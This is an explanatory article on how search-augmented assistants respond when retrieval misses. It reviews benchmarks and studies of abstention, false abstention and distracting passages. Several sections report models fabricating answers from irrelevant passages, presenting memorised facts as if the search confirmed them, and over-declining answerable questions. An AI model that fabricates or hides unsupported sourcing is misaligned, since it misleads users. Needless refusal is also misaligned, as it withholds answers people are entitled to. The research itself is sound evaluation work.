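# What search-augmented assistants do when retrieval comes back empty or off-target

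## How search-augmented assistants work and how a search can miss

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that answers with the help of documents from a search tool, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without a search tool, a model can draw only on its memory of what it learned in training, which papers call parametric knowledge. This memory ends at the training date and rarely covers private material such as a company's contracts. When a model answers a question beyond its memory, it often produces a fluent answer that no source supports. Searching when the question is asked can fill the gap if the search finds the right documents.

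*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of commercial AI search services, cites figures showing that information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in one year. It also cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Because so few people open the sources, users will rarely notice a failed search unless the assistant reports it.

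### The path of a question

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses a version of the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" with three short passages. One names Bong Joon-ho as the director, one gives Bong's birth year, 1969, and one mentions an award that the film won in 2019. Answering the question requires both of the first two passages, and the third is irrelevant.

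Before any questions arrive, the system's builder splits the documents into passages, or chunks, typically a few hundred tokens (word fragments) long (Hua and Xiao, 2026, *Semantics Delivery Network*). The passages go into an index, the collection from which the search tool can return results. When a question arrives, the tool scores passages against it and returns the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k results, where k is a setting. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave most of the models they tested five passages per search, while Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* lists a default of 50.

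Many systems then add a reranker. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a pipeline design common in industry, in which a separate language model compares the retrieved passages with the question, reorders them and passes on only the best. The system adds these passages to the answering model's prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer. An answer is grounded if the passages support it.

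Search tools score passages in two main ways. Keyword ranking counts shared words. Its best-known formula, BM25, gives a passage credit for each query word it contains. A rare word earns more than a common one, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a long passage earns less than a short one for the same matches. Written out, the score is a sum over the query's words t:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A))

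f(t) is the number of times t occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length in the index. IDF(t) is a weight that is higher when fewer passages contain t. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of t add less to the score, and b controls how much the passage's length affects it.

Embedding search compares meanings instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The tool converts the query the same way and returns the passages with the nearest vectors. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, describes the advantage as matching meaning "even when the wording differs".

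The *Parasite* question is hard for both methods. The award passage shares the rare word "Parasite" with the question, but the passage with the birth year shares only "was" and "born", which occur in millions of biographies. If k is two, BM25 will probably return the passages about the director and the award and miss the one with the birth year. Embedding search has a similar problem, because nothing in the question points to Bong until someone looks up the director.

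A search agent is an assistant that decides for itself when to search, reads the results and may search again before answering. It can avoid the problem by first looking up the director's name and then searching for Bong's date of birth. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search function, describes this kind of loop. Questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. According to the same page, Claude answers without searching when a request draws on established facts, so it may not search at all for a question about a famous director.

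Searching the live web takes more steps. As Hua and Xiao describe it, a search service returns addresses and short snippets, a separate program fetches the pages and strips out menus and advertising, and the application then splits the remaining text into pieces and ranks them. Some pages are lost along the way. When Hua and Xiao ran 1,430 addresses from live search results through a commercial page renderer, they got usable text from at most 75%.

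### Why a miss is usually silent

A web cache can report a miss when it lacks a page because it looks for an exact address, but a ranker has no equivalent test. It sorts the documents in its index by score and returns the top ones, so even if all of them are poor matches, they arrive in the same form as a perfect match.

Microsoft warns developers that its vector search returns k results whenever the index holds at least k documents, even for off-topic or nonsensical queries, because some vector is always the nearest. Sample output on the same page shows how little the scores can differ. For the query "what Azure services support full text search", Azure Search comes first with a similarity of 0.800, followed by Azure Application Insights, a monitoring product, at 0.789 and Azure Media Services at 0.787. If the index had no entry for Azure Search, the monitoring product would come first with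 nearly the same score.

A keyword search can return nothing if no passage contains any of the query's words. This rarely happens when the query is a whole question and the index is large, because some passage will contain a word like "director" or "born". Chandradevan and colleagues ran BM25 over 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for each test question, removed every passage that held the answer, but the search still returned a full list.

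Low relevance scores might still show that a search missed, but the model often does not receive them. The standard tool in that experiment supplied a rank, a title and a text for each passage. Anthropic lists the address, title, last update and content of each page, but no relevance score. The model therefore has to infer from the text alone that the search has failed.

The assistant also has to respond without information about why the search missed. Sometimes the index contains the answer but the search doesn't return it. Leung and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. Chunking had separated the explanation from the sentence that named the Philippines, so the passage referred only to "the country" and the retriever ranked it too low to return. A biography of Bong could be split the same way, leaving "He was born in 1969" in a passage that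 doesn't name him. In another of their cases, the search found a passage giving a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below its cut-off and the model reported that the documents did not mention the sentence.

In other cases, the index or the set of pages the assistant can reach doesn't contain the answer, which is called a coverage gap. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) gives an idea of how common this is for questions that require several linked facts. Where the search had missed the needed passage, a second round of retrieval with reranking improved accuracy by 25.3%. But in 27.3% of all reasoning steps, the search had already returned the expected passage, and the passage lacked the fact. The answer's words often appeared elsewhere in the collection, but no passage stated the connection that the step required, so a better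 retriever could not fix the problem.

### The kinds of miss

The *Parasite* question can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Kind of miss | What comes back | What marks it as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | No passages | The empty list, although the call counts as a success |
| Tool error | An error code in place of results | The code, if the software passes it on |
| Unrelated passages | Articles on tapeworms and fleas | The subject of the text |
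| On-topic passages without the answer | Reviews of the film, the 2019 award | The absence of any birth date |
| Partial evidence | The director's name without the birth year, or the year without the link to the film | A missing step in the reasoning |
| Outdated page | A copy of Bong's biography from before an editor corrected the year | Often nothing, unless the copy carries a date |

An off-target passage is any retrieved passage that does not support an answer, so the term covers both the tapeworm passages and the film reviews. The reviews are harder for a model because they contain the right names and resemble the question in both wording and meaning.

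Even when a miss produces a visible sign, that sign may not reach the model. When Anthropic's search tool hits a rate limit or receives too long a query, the interface still returns status code 200, the web's standard code for success, and puts the error in the body of the response. Software that checks only the status code will log the search as successful. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error, so anyone who reads the body can tell the two cases apart.

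Fetching a page can fail with even less warning. Chen, Canini and colleagues put unguessable codes in the text of test pages on their own servers, so a service could give the right code only if it had read that part of the page. No service read content that appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript. A biography page built that way would load normally but yield no biography. This is an unsignalled failure, meaning a tool call that reports success but returns nothing usable. The search service of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page and did not tell the user, so it would miss a birth date further down.

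The same study found that the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored copies of pages, so an answer can reflect the old version of a page for 30 minutes to a day or more after it changes. The services also store failures, so a page that once returned an error can stay out of answers after its owner has fixed it.

### When evidence is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard for judging whether a search has missed. It defines a context C, the set of facts given to the model, as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. For the *Parasite* question, the answer has to be a date, and the passages have to present it as the director's date of birth. The award year is also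 a date, but the passage that mentions it does not connect it with anyone's birth.

Joren and colleagues deliberately left the correct answer out of their definition of sufficient evidence, because a working system has no answer key to consult and the keys in test datasets contain errors. As a result, sufficient evidence may be wrong. If the only biography in the index misprints Bong's birth year as 1996, that biography and the passage naming the director are sufficient evidence for "1996", and a model that gives this answer has read its sources properly. Adding a second biography with the right year would make the evidence insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory or inconclusive information as insufficient. Sufficiency therefore measures whether the search gave the model enough information to answer, and the truth of the sources needs a separate check.

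Relevant evidence may be insufficient. The award passage and the passage naming Bong are both about the right film, but together they give no birth year. The birth-year passage is also insufficient on its own because it doesn't connect Bong with *Parasite*. Joren and colleagues allow a reader to combine stated facts but not to supply a missing link. For example, a context saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not show that Bob was born there. By this standard, insufficient evidence is common even in research datasets. Questions in MuSiQue require combining two to four facts, and each comes with 20 text snippets. The researchers' automatic rater classed 55.4% of the MuSiQue cases they sampled as insufficient.

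The *Parasite* question is also ambiguous, because two films have that name. Charles Band, born in 1951, directed an American horror film called *Parasite* in 1982. Under the definition, a context is sufficient for an ambiguous question if it distinguishes the possible readings and answers the one the user means. Passages that cover both films and both directors pass this test, even though the assistant still does not know which film the user means.

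### What the assistant can do after a miss

Suppose the search has returned only the award passage and the passage naming Bong. The assistant can abstain, which here means declining to answer because the evidence or the question doesn't allow it, not refusing a harmful request. A useful abstention would explain that the sources name the director but give no date of birth. The assistant can also ask the user for clarification, which makes most sense when the question is unclear, as with the two films. Or it can search again, either using Bong's name as the query or switching from a private index to the live web. A new search helps if the answer is in a source the assistant can search. In a coverage gap, it uses more resources and returns another full list of off-target passages.

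In the remaining options, the model gives an answer. If it remembers Bong's birth year, it can reply "1969" and add that the figure comes from its own knowledge, not the search. It can also reply "1969" without giving the source, and the user will assume the search confirmed it. Or it can take a value from an off-target passage and reply "2019". Chandradevan and colleagues found that 65% of the wrong answers their models gave after a silent miss came from a span of text in an irrelevant passage.

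Answers based on off-target passages can look reasonable. Leung and colleagues describe a model that said a company's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. Another model read passages about a firm's activities in 2018, found nothing about fundraising, and stated that the firm had raised no funds that December, which the passages didn't support. An assistant fabricates when it states as fact a value or finding that no tool returned and no passage supports, and this can be a negative claim as well as an invented number.

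Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should answer from memory when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues think the ideal assistant answers correctly whenever the context and its memory together suffice, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. They advise against abstaining every time the evidence falls short, since models often answer correctly anyway. Chen, Hua and Xiao object to training methods that reward a correct answer from memory as if the passages had supported it. They define sufficiency by the question and the passages, regardless of what the model knows. An unsupported "1969" is a success on the first view, but on the second it is a lucky result that hides a failed search, and the same habit will produce a wrong answer for a less famous director.

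The choice between these views depends on the use. Someone settling a bet about a film wants the year, and a year from the model's memory works well if the assistant says where it came from. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides needs the contract's own terms, and a plausible clause from the model's memory is worse than no answer. However, an assistant that grows too cautious will also decline questions that its evidence does answer, an error known as false abstention. The user who asked about Bong will then not get the year, even though the passages contain it.

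## How researchers test for missing answers

To measure how an assistant responds when retrieval fails, researchers need questions whose answers they know are missing and a rule for grading the responses. Ordinary user traffic provides neither, because nobody has checked which questions the index could have answered. Researchers therefore create their own test cases, and a poorly designed one can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

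### The main test designs

SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, is a reading test with no search step. Annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The paragraph answers some of these questions and only seems likely to answer others. For example, if a paragraph gives Bong Joon-ho's birth year but not his birthplace, "Where was Bong born?" would be unanswerable, and a model should give no answer. The annotators' questions replaced machine-generated ones, which, according to Chen, Hua and Xiao, models could recognise from surface features.

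Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to search results in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For their benchmark, RGB, they had ChatGPT write questions from recent news articles and fetched ten web pages per question through Google. They cut the pages into chunks of up to 300 tokens, kept the 30 chunks that best matched the question, and sorted the texts by whether they contained the answer. In the "negative rejection" test, the model receives only texts without the answer. For example, a question about the winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature might come with reports on the 2021 prize.

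A model passes this test if it outputs a fixed sentence saying that the documents don't contain enough information. This rule is easy to apply but too strict, because a reply such as "these articles only cover the 2021 prize" fails even though it tells the user something useful.

The six models in the original RGB experiments, which date from 2022 and 2023, often answered when they should have declined. Those results are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to compare systems, as in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026). Chen, Lin and colleagues chose then-recent news so that models could not answer from memory, but newer models have probably learned who won the 2022 prize. If one of them gives the right name, the test records a failure to decline.

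In NoMIRACL, a test in 18 languages by Thakur and colleagues, native speakers read the passages that a search returned for each question. If they found none relevant, the question counts as unanswerable, and the correct response is "I don't know." A separate set of questions, each with at least one relevant passage, shows how often a model wrongly gives that response.

In all these tests, a question counts as unanswerable if the passages in the prompt don't answer it, even if the answer is elsewhere in the index. Leung and colleagues describe a user who asked for the year of a company's governance report. The answer, 2018, was in the index, but the retrieved passages didn't give the report's year. Given those passages, the model should have abstained, even though the system as a whole should have answered.

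*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) tests the whole system. Its framework, UAEval4RAG, creates questions for any index a builder supplies. It extracts key phrases from the index, collects recent news about them, and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the index with each question. If none of the returned chunks contains an answer, it labels the question "out-of-database", which corresponds to a coverage gap. But if the index holds the answer and the search misses it, the framework will wrongly label the question unanswerable.

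UAEval4RAG also covers five other kinds of request: underspecified questions, false assumptions, nonsense, requests for an unsupported format such as a photo, and harmful requests. A language model judges whether each response is acceptable for its category. For an underspecified question, the assistant may decline, ask for clarification or cover several readings. In tests on 2024 models, since superseded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded acceptably to 95% of out-of-database questions about one Wikipedia collection and GPT-4o to 81%. For underspecified questions about the same collection, the rates were 30% and 17%.

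*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with answerable questions and introduces flaws into the questions or their passages. The researchers compiled 176 ways to do this, covering ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts alone can't settle. For example, a user might ask for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. Language models made the edits, and the researchers kept only those that every checking model approved. Each type of edit comes in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength, so the benchmark can detect excessive caution as well as guessing.

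On unanswerable questions, RefusalBench gives a model credit only if it outputs the code for the correct reason to decline, so the score reflects both whether the model declines and whether it identifies why. The best scores were 73.0% on the single-passage version, by Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% on the multi-document version, by DeepSeek-R1. Models often used the "missing information" code as a catch-all, and questions where information was in fact missing were among the easiest. The 47.4% therefore probably understates how often models decline when a fact is absent. However, models also answered unanswerable questions more often when they had several documents to read.

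*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) asks about invented companies, products and people so that models can't answer from memory. Three native Japanese speakers wrote 54 questions, each with supporting passages and related passages that don't answer it. The team made an unanswerable version of each question by removing all its supporting passages. They also added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages and translated the whole set into English. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each response matched the reference answer. When the answer is missing, the reference states that the model cannot answer.

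The LIT-RAGBench results, published in March 2026, cover models from 2025 or earlier. On the 60 English abstention questions, scores ranged from 81.7% for GPT-5 nano to 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The same Claude model scored 36.1% on the multi-document version of RefusalBench. The gap reflects differences between the tests more than the model's ability. LIT-RAGBench removes all the supporting evidence and accepts any clear statement that the answer is missing, while RefusalBench makes subtler changes and requires the model to give the exact reason for refusing.

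### Three ways to make evidence insufficient

Researchers can turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one by deleting a needed passage, replacing it with a distractor, or changing the question. Chen, Hua and Xiao illustrate these methods with a question about *Parasite*.

| Method | Question | Passages | What is missing | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director's name; Bong's birth year | Nothing: the answer is 1969 | None |
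| Deletion | Same | Director's name | Birth year | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | Same | Director's name; 2019 award | Birth year | Wording of the new passage |
| Question swap | Where was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director's name; Bong's birth year | Birthplace | Wording of the question |

Deleting passages imitates an index that lacks a document. The test's difficulty depends on how much the researcher removes. Deleting only the birth-year passage leaves the right name available, which strongly encourages the assistant to fill in the date. LIT-RAGBench removes all the supporting passages, which here would leave only the 2019 award and make the gap easier to notice.

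Substitution is closer to a real miss, in which the search still returns a full list of results, and it keeps the number of passages constant. In a question swap, the passages stay the same and remain on topic, so a model has to check whether they contain the specific fact needed to answer the new question. That question needs to fit the passages' topic. "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?" is a fair test, but "How deep is Lake Baikal?" is not, because passages about Bong are obviously irrelevant to it.

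### Clues that give the label away

If test cases with sufficient passages differ superficially from those without, a program can tell them apart without checking whether the passages answer the question. Researchers have begun to screen for such shortcuts. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025), for instance, introduces 3,048 unanswerable questions involving several linked facts, along with a measure of "cheatability".

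In September 2026, Chen, Hua and Xiao published an audit of these clues to prepare a fair test for RINSE, their own detector of insufficient evidence. They paired sufficient and insufficient cases built from the same material and scored each case on a single clue, such as its number of passages. They then calculated the fraction of pairs in which the sufficient case scored higher, counting ties as half. A useless clue gives a fraction of about 0.5, and a clue that always identifies the sufficient case gives 1.

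Using SQuAD 2.0, researchers tested whether they could detect missing answers just by counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count scored 0.993 when they paired passages with unrelated questions, but only 0.573 on the unanswerable questions that SQuAD's annotators wrote about each passage. A system tested only on unrelated questions could therefore get nearly all of them right by matching words, and its developers might wrongly conclude that it could judge evidence.

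In IIRC, a dataset of questions about articles that give incomplete information, having fewer passages was a strong clue that an answer was missing. Choosing the case with more passages as the answerable one scored 0.891. Deletion doesn't always create this problem. NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events, also uses deletion, but passage count scored only 0.563 there because its evidence sets range from one to 120 passages, so a short list doesn't reliably indicate a gap.

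Replacing a passage instead of removing it keeps the number of passages the same, but the wording can make the swap detectable. Chen, Hua and Xiao replaced supporting passages in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with passages from other questions. They weighted each question word by IDF, so that rare words counted for more, and measured the share of the total weight that each passage covered. The typical replacement covered 4.6%, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A program that looked only for the worst-matching passage in each set scored 0.941.

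To hide this clue, the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sides of each pair. The worst-matching passage was then usually one of the additions, and the score for this clue fell to 0.510. But a simple classifier given only the passages still scored 0.743 by using other differences in the text. Questions can also reveal the label. A classifier given only the question scored between 0.607 and 0.691 on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, IIRC, and a new set of questions about recent Wikipedia articles.

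These clues matter most for detectors, which developers may train on thousands of constructed cases. A model that only answers questions has not seen the matching case, so it has less opportunity to exploit the difference. Even so, an unrelated passage or an odd question makes it easier to abstain, and a model that scores well on such a test may not do as well on the near-misses that a real search returns.

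### Twelve open models with an instruction to abstain

Chen, Hua and Xiao also tested 12 language models with downloadable weights. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 cases with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones, drawn from six datasets. The number before "B" or "M" in each model's name is its size in billions or millions of parameters, the numbers set during training.

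| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases declined |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
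| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Every model answered at least 40% of the insufficient cases despite the instruction. On average, the models answered 63.6% of them and declined 13.9% of the sufficient cases. SmolLM2, the smallest, almost never declined. Larger models did not always do better on both measures. Qwen3-32B answered more insufficient cases than Qwen3-14B but declined fewer than half as many sufficient ones.

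Judging a model requires both columns. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer cases with insufficient evidence than Qwen3-8B, but it also declined 29.7% of the questions it could have answered. It was more reluctant to answer in general, and its decisions to answer or decline were only weakly related to the evidence.

None of the 12 is a frontier model, and several are years old, so these figures apply to small models that a company might run on its own hardware. The researchers also cut passages at 1,600 characters, which may have added errors by removing the answer from some cases labelled sufficient. An answer to an insufficient case may still be correct, because the model may have remembered the fact.

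### Measuring false abstention

Two rates summarise this kind of test:

abstention rate = insufficient cases declined / all insufficient cases

false-abstention rate = sufficient cases declined / all sufficient cases

Phi-4 declined to answer 180 of 300 insufficient cases (an abstention rate of 60%) and 55 of 300 sufficient cases (a false-abstention rate of 18.3%). The abstention rate is of little use without the false-abstention rate, because a model that always declines has an abstention rate of 100%.

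The balance also depends on how often the search fails. If it fails on 100 of 1,000 questions and Phi-4 behaves as it did in the test, the model will answer about 40 questions without evidence and decline about 165 that the evidence answers. A test with equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient cases can hide this difference, because most questions are answerable when retrieval is good, so even a modest false-abstention rate affects many users.

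LIT-RAGBench measures false abstention, or declining to answer when the answer is available, by asking the 54 questions with their supporting passages included. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best abstention score, declined 20 of them in English and eight in Japanese. GPT-5 declined five in English and two in Japanese, and its English abstention score was only 3.4 percentage points below Claude's. GPT-5 would have been the better choice for a system whose users mostly ask answerable questions. Each question changes the false abstention rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences between models are unreliable.

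Itai and colleagues found false abstentions where models had trouble reading the evidence. When they split a large table into shuffled chunks, models often declined to answer even though the chunks together held the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on the answerable questions overall, declined to answer 22.2% of them in English. Some false abstentions therefore happen because the model doesn't understand the evidence, and making it less cautious would only turn them into wrong answers.

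The RefusalBench results show a similar trade-off. On the single-passage version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it wrongly declined over 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one type tended to make more of the other.

Peng and colleagues calculate a joint score by adding 0.7 times the share of answerable questions that the system gets right to 0.3 times the share of unanswerable requests that it handles acceptably. On questions from MuSiQue, the strictest of their three prompts raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 61.7% to 88.0% but cut correct answers from 49.0% to 16.0%, for a joint score of only 37.6%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice, and a builder who puts more weight on unanswerable requests could rank the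 prompts differently.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows why this encourages guessing. A correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, so an abstention scores the same as a mistake. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to pick ones that guess.

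*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because some questions will remain unanswerable however good the search is.

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is:

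p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−k) = p(k + 1) − k

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p(k + 1) − k is at least zero. Rearranging gives the rule:

answer only if p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With k = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess, as it should when scored on plain accuracy. With k = 1, it should answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right.

With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If the model has a 90% chance of being correct about Bong's birth year, its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so it should abstain. At exactly 80%, both choices have an expected score of 0.

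The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. If one assistant answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another gets 70 right, 5 wrong and declines 25, the first wins on accuracy, 80% to 70%. With k = 4, the first scores 80 − 20 × 4 = 0 and the second scores 70 − 5 × 4 = 50.

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. A model can then adjust its caution, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. They tested the idea with four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy, this method appeared to make Gemini 3 Pro worse, lowering its score from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three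 models showed the same pattern.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the double-checking step, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose but still overestimated how often they were right.

SimpleQA supplies no documents, so anyone applying the same scoring to a search-augmented assistant must also decide whether a correct answer from memory earns a point or loses k points because no retrieved passage supports it. LIT-RAGBench and NeoQA largely avoid this choice because their facts are invented, so a model can answer correctly only by finding the answer in the passages or making a lucky guess.

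## When the passages are on topic but lack the answer

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives the example of a search for Abraham Lincoln's date of birth that returns a passage about his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, born on August 1, 1843. The passage has the right surname and a date, but it doesn't answer the question. A model given this passage may decline to answer, or it may reply "1843". The response depends on the model, the wording of the passage and the rest of the prompt.

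### Early experiments with irrelevant text

An influential early experiment used arithmetic problems instead of search results. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school problems that models of the time could solve and added to each one sentence irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father 20 years ago with Jessica's age.

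The researchers varied the irrelevant sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its numbers, which produced 58,052 test cases. When the models solved a problem in its original form with basic prompts, they also solved all of its variants no more than 18% of the time. This measure is strict because one failure among hundreds of variants counts against the whole problem. The size of the numbers made little difference, but the amount of wording the sentence shared with the problem mattered.

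The models in that study, Codex and GPT-3.5, are now obsolete. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a more tightly controlled version of the test in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that irrelevant text still caused later models to take wrong reasoning steps and make arithmetic errors. Training on problems with strong distractors reduced the effect.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) found that even a strong search engine lowered performance on StrategyQA and Fermi, two datasets whose questions require implicit reasoning or estimation. Random passages lowered it much further. The researchers tried using a small model to filter out irrelevant passages, and training the answering model on when to use search results.

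Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Noise* that documents that resembled the question but lacked the answer lowered accuracy. Surprisingly, adding random documents to the retrieved ones usually raised accuracy, by up to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%. The gain persisted when the random text came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia.

The benefit of adding random documents depended on how the experiment was run. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first reproduced it with the original setup, in which older models, compressed to save memory, had to answer in at most five tokens and the software cut them off after 15. They then used newer models, rewrote the prompt and allowed 100 tokens. Accuracy without the random documents rose, and the benefit shrank or disappeared. Cut-off and malformed answers had contributed substantially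 to the original effect, so a builder has no good reason to add random text to a prompt.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues replaced the division into related and random passages with a score. They give a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model does anything else:

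distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | question, passage)

If a model has a 90% probability of abstaining when it reads the passage about Lincoln's son, the passage's distracting effect is 0.1. But a model that ignores the passage and gives Lincoln's correct birth date from memory also counts as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since the model's memory should affect all their scores about equally.

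They applied the measure to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. Among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting on average. Adding a reranker made the top-ranked passages without the answer even more distracting. The researchers' explanation is that an irrelevant passage ranks highly only if it has features that the search system mistakes for relevance, and the same features then mislead the answering model. A better search tool should fail to find the answer less often, but its failures will be harder to recognise.

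The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage.

| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives facts about something close to the subject | The birth date of Lincoln's son |
| Hypothetical | Answers the question for a different situation | Anniversary customs in ancient Rome, for a question about fifth-anniversary gifts |
| Negation | States a wrong answer and denies it | Calling it a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
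| Hedged claim | States a wrong answer as a possibility | A method that the builders of the pyramids "may" have used |

Hedged claims were the most distracting of the four types on average, and related-topic passages were the least. An on-topic passage therefore does more harm when it also proposes a wrong answer, even if it expresses doubt about that answer.

Distracting passages can cause errors even when the correct passage is in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly when it had only the correct passage. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 reduced this to 80.1%, and adding one with an effect above 0.8 reduced it to 75.2%. Across the seven models, the highly distracting passages lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

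One question in the study was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distracting one says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting passage had much less effect on Llama-3.3-70B (0.04) than on Falcon (1.0).

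Training on highly distracting passages made models more accurate. When no passage contained the answer, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The training examples always gave the correct answer as the target, even when no passage supported it, so the model learned to rely more on its memory instead of abstaining. A builder who wants only grounded answers would need different training examples.

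### What happens inside the model

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compares how related and random documents affect a language model's internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which determines how the answer begins, and compared it with the state the same question produced without a document.

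Random documents changed the model's hidden state a great deal relative to no document, and the larger the change, the more likely the model was to abstain. Related documents without the answer changed it less. In Llama 4, the states for random documents had separated from the rest by layer 23, but those for helpful and merely related documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. A model can apparently detect an off-topic passage early, but it needs more processing to detect that an on-topic passage lacks the answer, and it often fails.

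The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA with one document per question. "Known" questions are those the model answered correctly without a document.

| Document | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: declined | Unknown: correct | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains or supports the answer | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
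| Related, no answer | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

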